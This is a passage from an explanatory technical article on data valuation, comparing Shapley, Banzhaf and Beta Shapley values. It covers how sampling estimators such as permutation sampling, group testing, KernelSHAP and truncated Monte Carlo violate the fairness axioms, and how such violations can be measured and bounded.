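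So anyone who gives up efficiency needs another reason for choosing the weights. Kwon and Zou's reason is noise. Adding a point to a large training set barely changes the model, and the point's average contribution depends heavily on which other points happen to be in the dataset. They prove that, for a dataset of fixed size, the variance of this average grows roughly with the square of the subset size, as long as the subset size is small compared with the square root of the dataset size. They also flipped 10% of the labels in datasets of 200 points. Clean points contributed clearly more than mislabelled ones in small subsets, but the two groups' contributions were indistinguishable in subsets of more than about 150 points.

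Beta Shapley draws the number t from a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two adjustable parameters. Beta(1,1) gives the ordinary Shapley value. With Beta(16,1), t averages 1/17, so a point typically joins about 6% of the other data.

Kwon and Zou tested the rules on 15 classification datasets with logistic regression. In finding flipped labels, Beta(16,1) had an average F1 score of 0.458, compared with 0.411 for the Shapley value and 0.178 for leave-one-out. They also trained models on a quarter of the data, picking points with higher values more often. Average accuracy was 75.7% with Beta(16,1), 74.9% with the Shapley value, 72.2% with random selection and only 56.4% with leave-one-out. But when they removed points one at a time, starting with the lowest values, the Shapley value did slightly better than the alternatives. They attribute this to the Shapley value's greater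 weight on large subsets, since removal starts from the full dataset. Considering only the smallest subsets didn't work best either, because models trained on so few points often failed.

In *Data Banzhaf*, Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia consider a different source of noise, the randomness of training. They valued 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random seeds for training a neural network. They measured how well the rankings from different runs agreed, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. The average agreement was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

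They explain the difference with the safety margin. Suppose one point contributes more than another by at least τ on average, at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the utilities that could reverse the order of two such points. Total error here is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all subsets. The margin is τ for leave-one-out and τ·2^(n/2−1) for the Banzhaf value, which they prove is the largest of any semivalue. For 20 points, their formulas give about 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for the Banzhaf value. A rule that concentrates its weight on a few subsets is vulnerable to errors in those subsets, and the Banzhaf value avoids this by weighting all subsets equally.

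The figure of 512 translates into a much smaller tolerance for error in each utility, because 20 points have over a million subsets and the errors accumulate. If each utility is off by about σ, the total error is about 1,024σ, so the guarantee for the Banzhaf value covers errors of up to half of τ in each utility. The guarantee for the Shapley value covers only about 1% of τ. As Wang and Jia acknowledge, these are worst-case guarantees, which hold even if an adversary chooses the errors. Random errors partly cancel out, so a ranking can survive much more noise than its safety margin suggests.

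A stable ranking is useful only if it also reflects data quality, and the Banzhaf value has a smaller advantage there. Wang and Jia trained neural networks on 13 datasets. When they used the values to set how often training sampled each point, the Banzhaf value gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13. Its lead over the Shapley value was usually one percentage point or less. It was best at finding flipped labels on only six datasets, and on a fraud dataset its F1 score was 0.47, compared with 0.65 for the Shapley value.

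The two papers also recommend quite different weights. Beta(16,1) puts most of its weight on small subsets. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so for a large dataset most of its weight falls on subsets with about half the points. With 1,000 points, over 99% of subsets have between 450 and 550. On the nine datasets where Wang and Jia could compare the two rules at finding flipped labels, the Banzhaf value did better on five and Beta(16,1) on four. The best weights seem to depend on the data, the model and the task.

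### When the values have to add up

Efficiency matters most for dividing a payment. Suppose a buyer pays $100 for each unit of utility in the four-point example, or $1,200 in total. The Shapley value assigns $350 each to the owners of a and b and $500 to the owner of c. Leave-one-out assigns $600 to the owner of c and leaves the other $600 unassigned. The Banzhaf value assigns the owners a total of $1,275, which is $75 more than the buyer paid.

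Rescaling the Banzhaf values so that they sum to the right total must break another axiom, by the uniqueness theorem, and the one it breaks is additivity. If we rescale for the whole test, the owner of c gets $494. If the buyer pays separately for the test's two topics, worth $600 each, and we rescale each payment, the owner gets only $467. Rescaling also breaks the dummy-player property. If we add the fifth point e, which always raises the utility by 2, its owner gets about $190 instead of $200. Leave-one-out values can't always be rescaled at all, because they are all 0 when every point in the dataset has a copy.

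This advantage of the Shapley value depends on a fixed price per unit of utility. Wang and Jia object that the utility in machine learning often isn't directly related to money, and a company might set aside a fixed sum for contributors however well the model performs. It would then have to rescale the Shapley values too, by a factor that depends on the model's score. If it set aside separate sums for separate tests, each contributor's total payment would generally differ from the payment based on one combined test. The rescaled Shapley values would still add up to the full sum and be equal for symmetric contributors, but so would rescaled Banzhaf values.

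The values don't need to add up when the aim is to find mislabelled images or choose which records to keep. Long before data valuation, the game theorist Weber made a similar distinction between dividing wealth equitably, for which efficiency is a natural requirement, and helping a player assess their prospects in a game. Dubey and colleagues developed semivalues for assessing prospects. A hospital deciding which records to check is closer to that second situation, and it can reasonably choose whichever semivalue finds the most errors in a sample it has already checked by hand.

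## Which axioms survive when values are estimated by random sampling?

The most common method, averaging over random joining orders, gives useless points exactly zero and distributes exactly the full utility, however few orders it uses. Ordinary sampling satisfies symmetry only on average, however, and other methods break other axioms. Rozemberczki and colleagues warn more generally that the Shapley axioms do not hold under approximation. They call this "the greatest unresolved issue" in applying the Shapley value to machine learning, because most papers justify the value by its axioms and then compute only an approximation.

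### One run, the average run and the limit

A sampled estimate depends on which orders or subsets we happen to draw, so an axiom can hold in three senses:

- **In every run:** the estimated values satisfy the axiom whatever we draw.
- **On average:** single runs may violate the axiom, but the average of the estimates over all possible runs satisfies it.
- **In the limit:** the violations shrink to zero as the number of samples grows.

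An estimator is unbiased if its average over all possible runs equals the exact value. Every unbiased estimator of the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms on average, because the exact value does. But a data market would normally pay contributors from one run, so the owners of two identical records could receive $600 and nothing, even though their payments would be equal on average.

Even if a property holds in the limit, we may also know little about how closely it holds for the number of samples we can draw. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) criticises earlier confidence intervals for the Shapley value because they relied on a theorem that is exact only for infinitely many samples and leaves an unknown error for any finite number.

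### Averaging over shared random orders

Permutation sampling draws a random order of all the points, adds them one at a time, and records each point's marginal contribution. It repeats this for many orders and averages each point's contributions. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, a survey by Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025), finds that permutation sampling is the most widely used sampling method.

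With one order, permutation sampling is the same as the fixed-order rule, which gives 6, 0, 6 and 0 for the order a, c, b, d. That rule satisfies the dummy-player property and efficiency, and averaging over several orders preserves both. If the utility is noise-free, both properties hold in every run, so d always gets 0 and the values always sum to 12.

Symmetry holds only on average. In any one order, whichever of the duplicates a and b joins first gets 6 or 9, and the other gets 0. The difference between their values has a standard deviation of about 7.1 for one order, and averaging over m orders divides this by √m. With 100 orders, the standard deviation is still about 0.7, a fifth of each duplicate's exact value of 3.5.

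Efficiency also requires all the points to share the same orders. Maleki and colleagues note that reusing each order for every player doesn't weaken their error bounds. Suppose instead that each point drew its own order. If a drew c, a, b, d, it would get 9. b would also get 9 from c, b, a, d, and c would get 6 from a, b, c, d. The total would be 24, twice the utility of the full dataset.

### Separate subsets for each point

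Stratified sampling reduces the randomness of the estimates, but the points no longer share the same orders. The version by Wu and colleagues draws separate random subsets for each point, at every size from 0 to n − 1. It averages the point's contributions within each size, then averages over the sizes. Every size therefore counts equally, whereas in permutation sampling a point may by chance join early too often, when its contributions are usually larger.

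Suppose each point in the four-point example draws one subset of each size:

| Point | Subsets drawn | Contributions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ∅, {c}, {c, d}, {b, c, d} | 6, 9, 9, 0 | 6 |
| b | ∅, {a}, {a, c}, {a, c, d} | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| c | ∅, {a}, {a, b}, {a, b, d} | 3, 6, 6, 6 | 5.25 |
| d | any | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The dummy-player property holds in every run, because each point's estimate is an average of its own marginal contributions. Symmetry and efficiency hold only on average across runs. Here, the estimate for point a is four times that for its copy b, and the values sum to 12.75.

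The violations should nevertheless be smaller with enough samples, because the estimates vary less. Wu and colleagues prove that the best stratified plan has no more variance than permutation sampling with the same number of sampled contributions per point. They valued 100 points on each of nine datasets with logistic regression. When they drew more small subsets, the variance was 22 to 43 times lower than with permutation sampling. Extra computation offsets part of this advantage, because each contribution in a stratified sample needs two trained models, one with the point and one without it. Permutation sampling adds points in a shared order, so it needs only one new model per point.

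Skipping some subset sizes reduces computation. Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, sample only small or medium-sized subsets. For many regularised models, adding one point to a subset of size k changes the test loss by at most an amount proportional to 1/k, so they expect large subsets to matter little. They also leave out the smallest subsets, because models trained on very few points are noisy.

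Restricting subset sizes changes the quantity we are estimating. The new target is another semivalue, which keeps every axiom except efficiency. If we used only subsets of size one in the four-point example, the estimates would approach 5, 5, 5 and 0. They sum to 15 instead of 12, and drawing more subsets would not correct this.

Watson and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of handwritten digits. Using subsets with 20–30% of the data reduced the running time from 817 to 82 seconds, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the one from permutation sampling. Subsets with between a third and two thirds of the data took 139 seconds and gave a correlation of 0.98. They say that approximating the Shapley value itself matters for fair compensation, but a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the payments add up to the right total.

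Numerical shortcuts can change the quantity being estimated in the same way. The Shapley value averages a point's expected marginal contribution over all t from 0 to 1, where t is the probability that each other point joins. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe estimators that use only evenly spaced values of t. With t = 0, 1/2 and 1 and the standard trapezoid rule, the estimates in our example approach 3.375 for a and b, 4.875 for c and 0 for d, for a total of 11.625, even with unlimited samples at each t. A finer grid would reduce the error.

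### Comparing different subsets

The estimators described so far compare the same subset with and without a point. Other estimators compare unrelated subsets, so one trained model provides information about every point. This can save much training, but an individual run may then give a nonzero value to a point that adds nothing to any subset, which violates the null-player axiom.

**Maximum sample reuse**, which Wang and Jia introduced for the Banzhaf value, draws random subsets and evaluates each one once. A point's estimate is the average utility of the subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't. Suppose we draw {a, d}, with a utility of 6, and {c}, with a utility of 3. The estimate for d is 6 − 3 = 3, although adding d never changes a subset's utility. The estimate includes a's contribution because a and d were in the same subset. Over many subsets, d appears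 equally often with and without a, so its estimate approaches 0.

**Group testing** takes its name from testing pooled samples for a defect. Jia and colleagues use it to estimate the difference between every pair of Shapley values:

1. Draw a subset size k between 1 and n − 1, with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k).
2. Draw a random subset of that size and evaluate its utility.
3. After T subsets, estimate the difference between points i and j as

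$$\Delta_{ij}=\frac{Z}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(\beta_{ti}-\beta_{tj}),\qquad Z=2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

4. Find values that sum to v(N) and match these differences within a small tolerance.

Here u_t is the utility of subset t, and β_ti is 1 if the subset contains i and 0 otherwise. For four points, Z is 11/3. If the sampled subsets are again {a, d} and {c}, matching the differences exactly gives a and d 7.125 each, c 1.625 and b −3.875. The last step guarantees efficiency in every run, but here the useless point d ties with a for the highest value.

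Jia and colleagues show that group testing needs fewer trained models than permutation sampling for the same theoretical error guarantee. Ignoring logarithms, the number of models grows roughly in proportion to n instead of n².

**KernelSHAP**, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee developed for explaining predictions, treats the problem as a regression. It looks for values φ whose sums over the sampled subsets best match the utilities:

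$$\min_{\phi}\sum_S w_S\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad w_S=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}|S|(n-|S|)}$$

The values must sum to v(N). If we use all the subsets, the solution is the exact Shapley value. Suppose we sample only {a, d}, {c} and {a, b}, with utilities of 6, 3 and 6. The values must then satisfy φ_a + φ_d = 6, φ_c = 3 and φ_a + φ_b = 6, and sum to v(N) = 12. The only solution gives every point, including d, a value of 3.

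The table compares one possible run of each method. The last column gives the total, which should be 12 for the methods that estimate the Shapley value.

| Method and sample | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling: order a, c, b, d | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Stratified sampling: subsets above | 6 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 0 | 12.75 |
| Maximum sample reuse: {a, d}, {c} | 3 | – | −3 | 3 | – |
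| Group testing: {a, d}, {c} | 7.125 | −3.875 | 1.625 | 7.125 | 12 |
| KernelSHAP: {a, d}, {c}, {a, b} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Maximum sample reuse cannot estimate b's value because neither subset contains b. In practice people use more samples, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't rule them out.

Group testing with exactly matched differences is unbiased, so d's value averages 0 over many runs, but KernelSHAP satisfies the axioms only in the limit, not exactly on average. According to Rozemberczki and colleagues, Ian Covert and Su-In Lee found that KernelSHAP has a small bias but much less variance than an unbiased version. Someone who runs the method once may reasonably prefer the biased version.

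Jia and colleagues also propose compressive permutation sampling, which assumes that most points have values close to the average. It starts each point at v(N)/n and computes the smallest corrections that fit random combinations of the observed marginal contributions. Point d starts at 3, so its estimated value is 0 only if its correction is exactly −3.

### Adding up values for separate tests

Additivity depends on whether the samples are the same for every utility. Suppose we draw one list of orders and use it for v, w and v + w. Each marginal contribution under v + w is the sum of the contributions under v and w, so the averages also add up. The same argument applies to any method that combines the utilities of fixed subsets with fixed weights. Stratified sampling, maximum sample reuse, KernelSHAP and group testing with exactly matched differences therefore satisfy additivity in every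 run if they use the same subsets for every utility.

In the two-topic test, the order c, a, b, d gives point a values of 6 on the first topic and 3 on the second, which add up to its 9 on the whole test. But if we draw b, a, c, d for the first topic and a, b, c, d for the second, point a gets 0 on both, and the sum no longer matches that 9. Additivity holds only on average when we draw the orders separately.

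We can easily use the same samples for several utilities when they differ only in the test questions. We train one model on each sampled subset, save its score on every question, and add up the scores in whatever groups we need, with no extra training.

Additivity can also fail when a method uses early results to decide what to sample next. Wu and colleagues show that the best stratified plan draws subsets of each size in proportion to the standard deviation of a point's contributions at that size. These standard deviations differ between utilities, so a method that estimates them may draw different subsets for each utility. Wu and colleagues instead recommend a fixed formula, such as drawing subsets of size k in proportion to 1/(k + 1), which gives every utility the same plan.

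Stopping rules cause the same problem. Ghorbani and Zou sample until the averages stabilize, and Watson and colleagues stop when the average relative change over 100 iterations falls below 5%. One topic might need 500 orders and another 2,000, so even ordinary permutation sampling can produce values that don't add up unless we use the same number of orders for both.

Compressive permutation sampling can violate additivity even when it uses the same orders for v, w and v + w, because the smallest corrections for v + w generally aren't the sum of the smallest corrections for v and for w.

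### Truncating the orders

Truncated Monte Carlo, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced with the first Data Shapley experiments, saves computation by stopping partway through each order. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the full dataset and record its utility, v(N). Choose a tolerance. Ghorbani and Zou base it on how much the same model's score varies when they resample the test set.
2. Draw a random order and start with no data.
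3. Before adding each point, compare the current utility with v(N). If they differ by at least the tolerance, train a model with the point added and credit the point with the change.
4. If they differ by less than the tolerance, give that point and all later points zero, without training any more models.
5. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

Truncation is based on the idea that points added to a large training set usually change the score by less than the noise in the test set. Ghorbani and Zou report that it greatly reduces computation without introducing significant bias. Lin and colleagues list many later methods that combine truncation with permutation sampling.

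But truncation breaks additivity even when every utility uses the same orders. Take the order c, a, b, d and a tolerance of 5:

| Utility | a | b | c | d | Sum | Full utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| First topic | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Second topic | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Two topics added | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 12 |

On the whole test, the utility is 3 after c joins, which is 9 below the full utility, so the method continues and credits a with 9. On the second topic, the utility is also 3 after c joins, but this is only 3 below the full utility of 6, so the method stops and credits a with 0 instead of 3.

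Sampling more orders doesn't solve the problem. With a tolerance of 5, a's estimate approaches 3.5 on the whole test, but 3 on the first topic and 0 on the second, which add up to only 3. Additivity fails in all three senses because truncation removes contributions from the quantity we are estimating.

Efficiency also fails, but by a limited amount. The credits in each order add up to the utility at the stopping point, which differs from v(N) by less than the tolerance, so the total of the averaged values does too. On the second topic, the estimates approach a total of 5 instead of 6.

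Null players still get exactly zero, because truncation sets contributions to zero and theirs are zero already. Other dummy players lose part of their value. Suppose we add point e, which always raises the utility by 2, and keep the tolerance at 5. Whenever c and at least one of a and b have joined before e, the utility is 2 below the new total of 14, so e gets 0. This happens in 5/12 of the orders, so e's estimate approaches about 1.17 instead of 2. Symmetry holds on average because the stopping rule depends only on the utilities, but it can fail in a single run.

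We can restore additivity by using the whole test to choose the stopping points and applying them to every topic. In the example, the calculation for the second topic would then continue until *a* joins, and *a* would get 6 + 3 = 9. Efficiency would still fail whenever the whole-test calculation stopped early.

### Clipping negative values

People may clip negative values to zero because they can't charge contributors for bad data. Like truncation, clipping depends on the utility and breaks additivity. Suppose a point f always lowers the score on the first topic by 2 and raises the score on the second by 3. Its exact value for the whole test is 1, which clipping leaves unchanged. If we clip its value for each topic and then add the results, f gets 0 + 3 = 3.

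Clipping also breaks efficiency, in the opposite direction to the truncation example. With f in the dataset, the exact values on the first topic are 3, 3, 0, 0 and −2, which sum to 4. Clipping the −2 to 0 raises the sum to 6, so a buyer who paid a fixed price per unit would pay 50% more than the improvement was worth. Scaling the clipped values down to sum to 4 would restore efficiency but not additivity. Jia and colleagues prove that leave-one-out values also generally stop being additive when they are scaled to sum to the full utility.

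Clipping negative values to zero also turns random errors into a bias. Suppose an estimator assigns a useless point a value of 3 in half the runs and −3 in the other half. The average is 0 before clipping and 1.5 afterwards, so a method that satisfied the null-player property on average no longer does.

These violations matter less for selecting data. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 images of skin lesions from a web search and valued each by how much it helped a model classify expert-labelled images. They deleted the images with negative values and trained a new model on the rest, giving more weight to images with higher values. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

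### Noise in the utility itself

Randomness in training or a language-model judge can introduce errors into the values even if we use every subset. Suppose each of the fifteen non-empty subsets in the four-point example has an independent error with standard deviation σ. Under the exact Shapley formula, the value of d then has a standard deviation of 0.52σ, and the gap between the duplicates a and b has one of 0.75σ.

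If we save one score per subset, the saved scores define a game, and the exact formula satisfies every axiom for that game. The values sum to the saved score of the full dataset. But d is no longer a null player in this game, and a and b are no longer symmetric, so the axioms no longer require d's value to be zero or a's and b's values to be equal. Sampling more orders from the saved scores only brings us closer to the exact values for this noisy game. To reduce the noise, we have to train or judge again.

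Even if we retrain the model for every order, the values estimated by permutation sampling sum to the full dataset's average score over those training runs. Within each order, the score after adding one point is also the starting score for the next point's contribution, so the intermediate scores cancel when we add the contributions. The scores don't cancel this way in stratified sampling.

Watson and colleagues describe two ways to define the utility when a model learns from examples in random order:

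- **Fixed sequence:** choose one sequence for each subset, for example by taking its points from a single sequence of the whole dataset. Each subset then has one utility. But if a comes before c in the sequence and b comes after c, training on {a, c} can produce a different model from training on {b, c}. The copies are then not symmetric.
- **Expected utility:** average the score over all possible training sequences. This makes exact copies symmetric again, but estimating each utility requires many training runs.

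Watson and colleagues use fixed sequences in their experiments, which avoids repeated training. The resulting values describe what the points contribute to models trained in particular ways, whereas values based on expected utility describe what they contribute to a typical model.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan averaged several ratings of each AI-written summary, which reduces the noise from the judge but not the randomness in writing the summary. Reducing that randomness would require generating several summaries from the same documents.

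### Cheap repairs

The easiest violation to repair is unequal treatment of known duplicates. After estimating the values, we replace those of a and b with their average. The order a, c, b, d then gives a, b, c and d the values 3, 3, 6 and 0 instead of 6, 0, 6 and 0. The total doesn't change, null players still get zero, and additivity still holds if it did before. The repair requires no new models, but it covers only known symmetric points. A search for identical files would miss documents that are worded differently but improve a summary equally.

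Another option is to pair each sampled order with a copy in which a and b swap places. The orders a, c, b, d and b, c, a, d together give each duplicate 3. For exact duplicates and a noise-free utility, swapping gives the same result as averaging the values, because each point takes over the other's contribution. Swapping is more useful when two points look similar but may not be symmetric, because it removes the advantage of joining first and preserves any real difference between them. However, it requires extra training.

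Rozemberczki and colleagues describe a related method, antithetic sampling, which pairs a random order with its reverse. This doesn't guarantee symmetry, since the order c, a, b, d and its reverse average 4.5 for a and 3 for b. But it doesn't require knowing which points are duplicates, and in this example, arranging 100 orders in 50 such pairs reduces the typical gap between a and b from about 0.7 to 0.17.

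We can also remove points that we know are null, such as empty submissions, before running group testing or KernelSHAP. Removing them doesn't change the other points' exact Shapley values, and it prevents the estimator from assigning the null points nonzero values.

Correcting the total without breaking another axiom is harder. The stratified estimates above sum to 12.75, 0.75 too much. Subtracting an equal amount from all four points would give d −0.1875 instead of 0. Scaling the values down would leave d at 0 but break the dummy-player property, as it does for the Banzhaf value. If the total has to be right in every run, it is simpler to use shared random orders from the start and then average the values of known duplicates.

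## How can a violation be measured and bounded?

An exact axiom either holds or fails, so paying the owners of two duplicates $350 and $351 breaks symmetry, just as paying them $600 and nothing does. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) separate small violations from large ones in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* by allowing the estimates some error and asking how likely they are to stay within it.

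### From exact axioms to tolerances

Zhou and colleagues use a relative tolerance ε₁ and an absolute tolerance ε₂. If φ_i is a point's exact Shapley value and φ̂_i is its estimate, the allowed error is

$$t_i=\epsilon_1|\phi_i|+\epsilon_2$$

They then state three conditions:

- **Approximate nullity:** if φ_i = 0, then φ̂_i lies between −ε₂ and ε₂.
- **Approximate symmetry:** if φ_i = φ_j, then φ̂_i and φ̂_j differ by at most t_i + t_j.
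- **Approximate desirability:** if i adds at least as much as j to every subset containing neither, and more to at least one, then φ̂_i is not lower than φ̂_j by t_i + t_j or more.

Estimates have probably approximate Shapley fairness if all three conditions hold for all points at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50 pairs of duplicates, the run fails if even one pair is outside its tolerance.

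The exact version of desirability requires a higher value for i than for j, and the Shapley value satisfies it. Leave-one-out violates it in the four-point example, because it gives 0 to both a and d, although a adds 6 to the empty set and d adds nothing to any set.

With ε₁ and ε₂ both set to 0.1, the estimate for d must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the estimates for a and b can differ by up to 0.9. The estimate for a can be lower than the one for d, but by less than 0.55.

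### The fidelity score and its guarantee

The fidelity score measures how large a point's value is compared with the noise in its estimate:

$$f_i=\frac{\left(|\phi_i|+\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}$$

The ratio ε₂/ε₁ keeps the score above zero for points whose exact value is 0. Zhou and colleagues use the lowest score f among all n points to bound δ, in three steps:

1. Chebyshev's inequality says that an unbiased estimate misses by more than k standard deviations with probability at most 1/k². The allowed error t_i equals ε₁√f_i standard deviations, so the probability of exceeding it is at most 1/(ε₁²f_i).
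2. If every estimate is within its allowed error, all three conditions hold, because the difference between two estimates can be wrong by at most t_i + t_j.
3. The probability that at least one estimate exceeds its allowed error is at most the sum of the n separate probabilities.

The result is their Proposition 1:

$$\delta=\frac{n}{\epsilon_1^2 f}\ \text{ in general,}\qquad \delta=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{\epsilon_1^2 f}\right)^{n}\ \text{ for independent estimates}$$

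The estimates are independent if each point draws its own orders, and dependent if points share them.

With 100 points, a relative tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lowest fidelity score must be at least 100/(0.01 × 0.05) = 200,000 if the estimates are dependent. If they are independent, it must be at least about 195,000, which is only 2.5% lower.

A point's fidelity score is proportional to the number of contributions we sample for it. If the standard deviation of a point's contributions equals its value, one contribution gives a score of about 1, so the point needs about 200,000 contributions. A hundred such points need 20 million in total.

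For dependent estimates, the total work grows in proportion to n²/(ε₁²δ), where n is the number of points. For independent estimates, Zhou and colleagues give n/(ε₁²(1 − (1 − δ)^{1/n})). This total also grows roughly with n², although they describe it as linear in n, because the factor 1 − (1 − δ)^{1/n} shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

### Why the bound is so demanding

At a score of 200,000, the 10% tolerance is about 45 standard deviations wide. Chebyshev's inequality requires this width because it holds for every possible distribution of errors. If the errors were normally distributed, 3.5 standard deviations would be enough for 100 points, which corresponds to a score of about 1,200.

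A normal approximation has an unknown error for any finite number of samples. Chebyshev's inequality avoids this problem, and so does Hoeffding's, which Maleki and colleagues also use to give a bound. Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the contributions instead of their variance, and the number of samples it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ instead of with 1/δ. If we allow each of the 100 points a failure probability of 0.0005, Hoeffding's inequality needs fewer samples than Chebyshev's whenever the range is less than about 22 standard deviations.

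The bound is also loose because it requires every estimate to be accurate, which fairness doesn't. In the four-point example, with ε₁ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a negligible ε₂, Proposition 1 requires about 8,650 shared orders. But permutation sampling always values d at exactly 0, and only the gap between a and b can break one of the three conditions. About 400 orders keep this gap within tolerance 95% of the time, according to a normal approximation.

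### Sampling the least certain values

Zhou and colleagues also propose greedy active estimation, which tries to raise the lowest fidelity score as far as possible with a given number of samples:

1. Sample a few contributions for every point, and use them to estimate its value, variance and fidelity score.
2. Choose the point with the lowest estimated score.
3. Draw a subset size, then a random subset of that size, and record the point's contribution to it. The method favours sizes at which contributions tend to be large, and reweights the contributions to compensate.
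4. Update the estimate and the score, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In the four-point example, the contributions of a and b vary far more than those of c, and those of d don't vary at all. The greedy rule therefore uses about 48% of its samples on each of a and b and 4% on c. This makes the lowest score 1.9 times as high as an equal split would. Measuring each contribution requires training two models, compared with one in permutation sampling. Even so, for the same number of trained models, the variance of the gap between a and b would be about 46% lower than with shared orders, if we ignore the starting samples.

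The greedy rule can also stop sampling a point too early. A point that adds nothing in any of its starting samples has an estimated variance of zero and so an infinite fidelity score, and the rule never samples it again. With 20 starting samples, a point that contributes in only 2% of orders has a 67% chance of getting stuck at a value of zero, while its copy may get a positive value. Zhou and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased, but the proof doesn't account for how the number of samples depends on earlier results.

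Choosing subset sizes from past results carries a risk too, so the method has a setting that mixes the learned probabilities with equal ones. In a test with ten data providers and credit card data, the version without mixing made 10.8 ranking errors on average, compared with 3.6 for ordinary Monte Carlo sampling. The best mixed version made 1.2. (These figures count each misordered pair twice.)

### Experiments with duplicates and nearly useless points

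To test symmetry, Zhou and colleagues picked 50 training points at random and copied each one, for a total of 100. They trained logistic regression on a synthetic dataset and on the forest cover dataset Covertype, with test accuracy as the utility. They compared greedy active estimation with Monte Carlo sampling, stratified sampling, Owen sampling, Sobol sampling and an unbiased version of KernelSHAP. Each method got 20 starting contributions per point and a budget of 2,000 more.

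They counted the pairs of copies whose estimates differed by more than t_i, half the difference that approximate symmetry allows. On the synthetic dataset, greedy active estimation had fewer such pairs than the other methods. On Covertype, the ratio between the two copies' estimates was also closer to 1 with greedy active estimation. The lowest fidelity score rose with more samples for greedy active estimation but stayed close to zero for the other methods.

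The ratio of two estimates is a poor measure of a violation when the values are near zero. Estimates of 0.001 and 0.0001 have a ratio of 10, though the difference may be worth less than a cent. Comparing the difference with a typical value is more informative.

These results don't depend on Proposition 1, which would have guaranteed very little here. Even a lowest score of 10,000 guarantees only a 37% probability of fairness within 10%. With an average of 40 contributions per point, the standard deviation of a point's contributions would have to be about 6% of its value to reach that score, and for point a in our example it is 104%.

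For nullity, Zhou and colleagues looked at nearly useless points, since exact null players are rare. They valued 20 points from a breast cancer dataset, scaled the values to sum to 1, and added up the absolute errors for all points with a value between −0.01 and 0.01:

| Method | Total error on nearly useless points |
|---|---|
| Greedy active estimation, best setting | 0.014 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.021 |
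| Stratified sampling | 0.029 |
| Sobol | 0.063 |
| Owen | 0.063 |
| KernelSHAP, unbiased version | 0.644 |

If a buyer paid out $1,200 according to these values, the errors on nearly useless points would total about $770 with KernelSHAP and $25 with Monte Carlo sampling. The original KernelSHAP might do better if its variance is lower, as Rozemberczki and colleagues report, but Zhou and colleagues consider it less efficient.

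The advantage over Monte Carlo is less certain. The difference of 0.007 is only about 1.4 times its standard error over ten trials, and 0.014 is the best result from four settings. The worst of the four, 0.0213, is about the same as the Monte Carlo result.

Another way to handle nearly useless data is to set small values to zero. *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) values data at zero unless its benefit is statistically significant. This prevents most payments for noise, but with a 5% threshold, up to one in twenty worthless datasets would still get a positive value. The cutoff can also break additivity, because a dataset's benefit may be significant on the whole test set but not on either half, which gives it a positive value on the whole and zero on each half.

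### Measuring additivity and efficiency

Zhou and colleagues leave out additivity because they consider only one utility function. We can add a tolerance for it by the same reasoning. If a point's estimates under the utility functions v, w and v + w are each within their allowed error, the estimate under v + w differs from the sum of the other two by at most the sum of the three allowed errors.

Greedy active estimation can break additivity even when this gap stays within tolerance. In the two-topic test, c is null on the first topic and gets no samples there after the start, but it contributes on the second, so the greedy rule samples it further. Separate runs for each topic and for the whole test therefore use different subsets, and the two topic estimates generally don't sum to the whole-test estimate. We can avoid this by choosing the samples in a run on the whole test and reusing them,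 with the same weights, for both topics.

They also leave out efficiency, partly because they consider it hard to verify in practice. But checking whether a set of estimates adds up to the full utility requires training only one more model, on all the data.

### Axiom checks in recent benchmarks

Benchmarks of data valuation mostly measure things other than axiom violations. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for large language models, scores methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased content, and tracing facts to their sources. In its tests, no method was best at every task, and simple baselines were sometimes good enough. Lin and colleagues built SVBench, a software framework for comparing ways of computing Shapley values. Their evaluation covers the amount of computation, approximation error, privacy and interpretability.

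The clearest list of axiom checks is in a review by Chen and Fan (2026), *Evaluation Metrics for Data Valuation Methods*. They suggest checking how far the values are from adding up to the full utility, whether equivalent contributors get consistent values, and whether contributors with values near zero have negligible effects. They don't list a check for additivity. Their published code implements none of these checks, only the seven data-science metrics, such as accuracy after removing data.

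Their check for null players also tests the converse of the axiom. The axiom requires that a point with no effect get zero, while the check takes points that got zero and tests whether they have an effect. If a method gave d a value of 3, the check would not include d. It could also flag a correct value, since a point that helps some subsets and harms others can have a Shapley value of exactly 0.

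### A test for any valuation scheme

We can test a scheme without knowing the exact values, by planting data for which the axioms tell us the right answer:

1. **Plant duplicates.** Copy several dozen points, some valuable and some not, and give the copies new names and random positions in the dataset.
2. **Plant a null point.** Add a record that cannot affect the model, such as an empty file that the training code discards. A record of random noise won't work, because training on it changes the model. The empty record also must not change the order in which training uses the other data.
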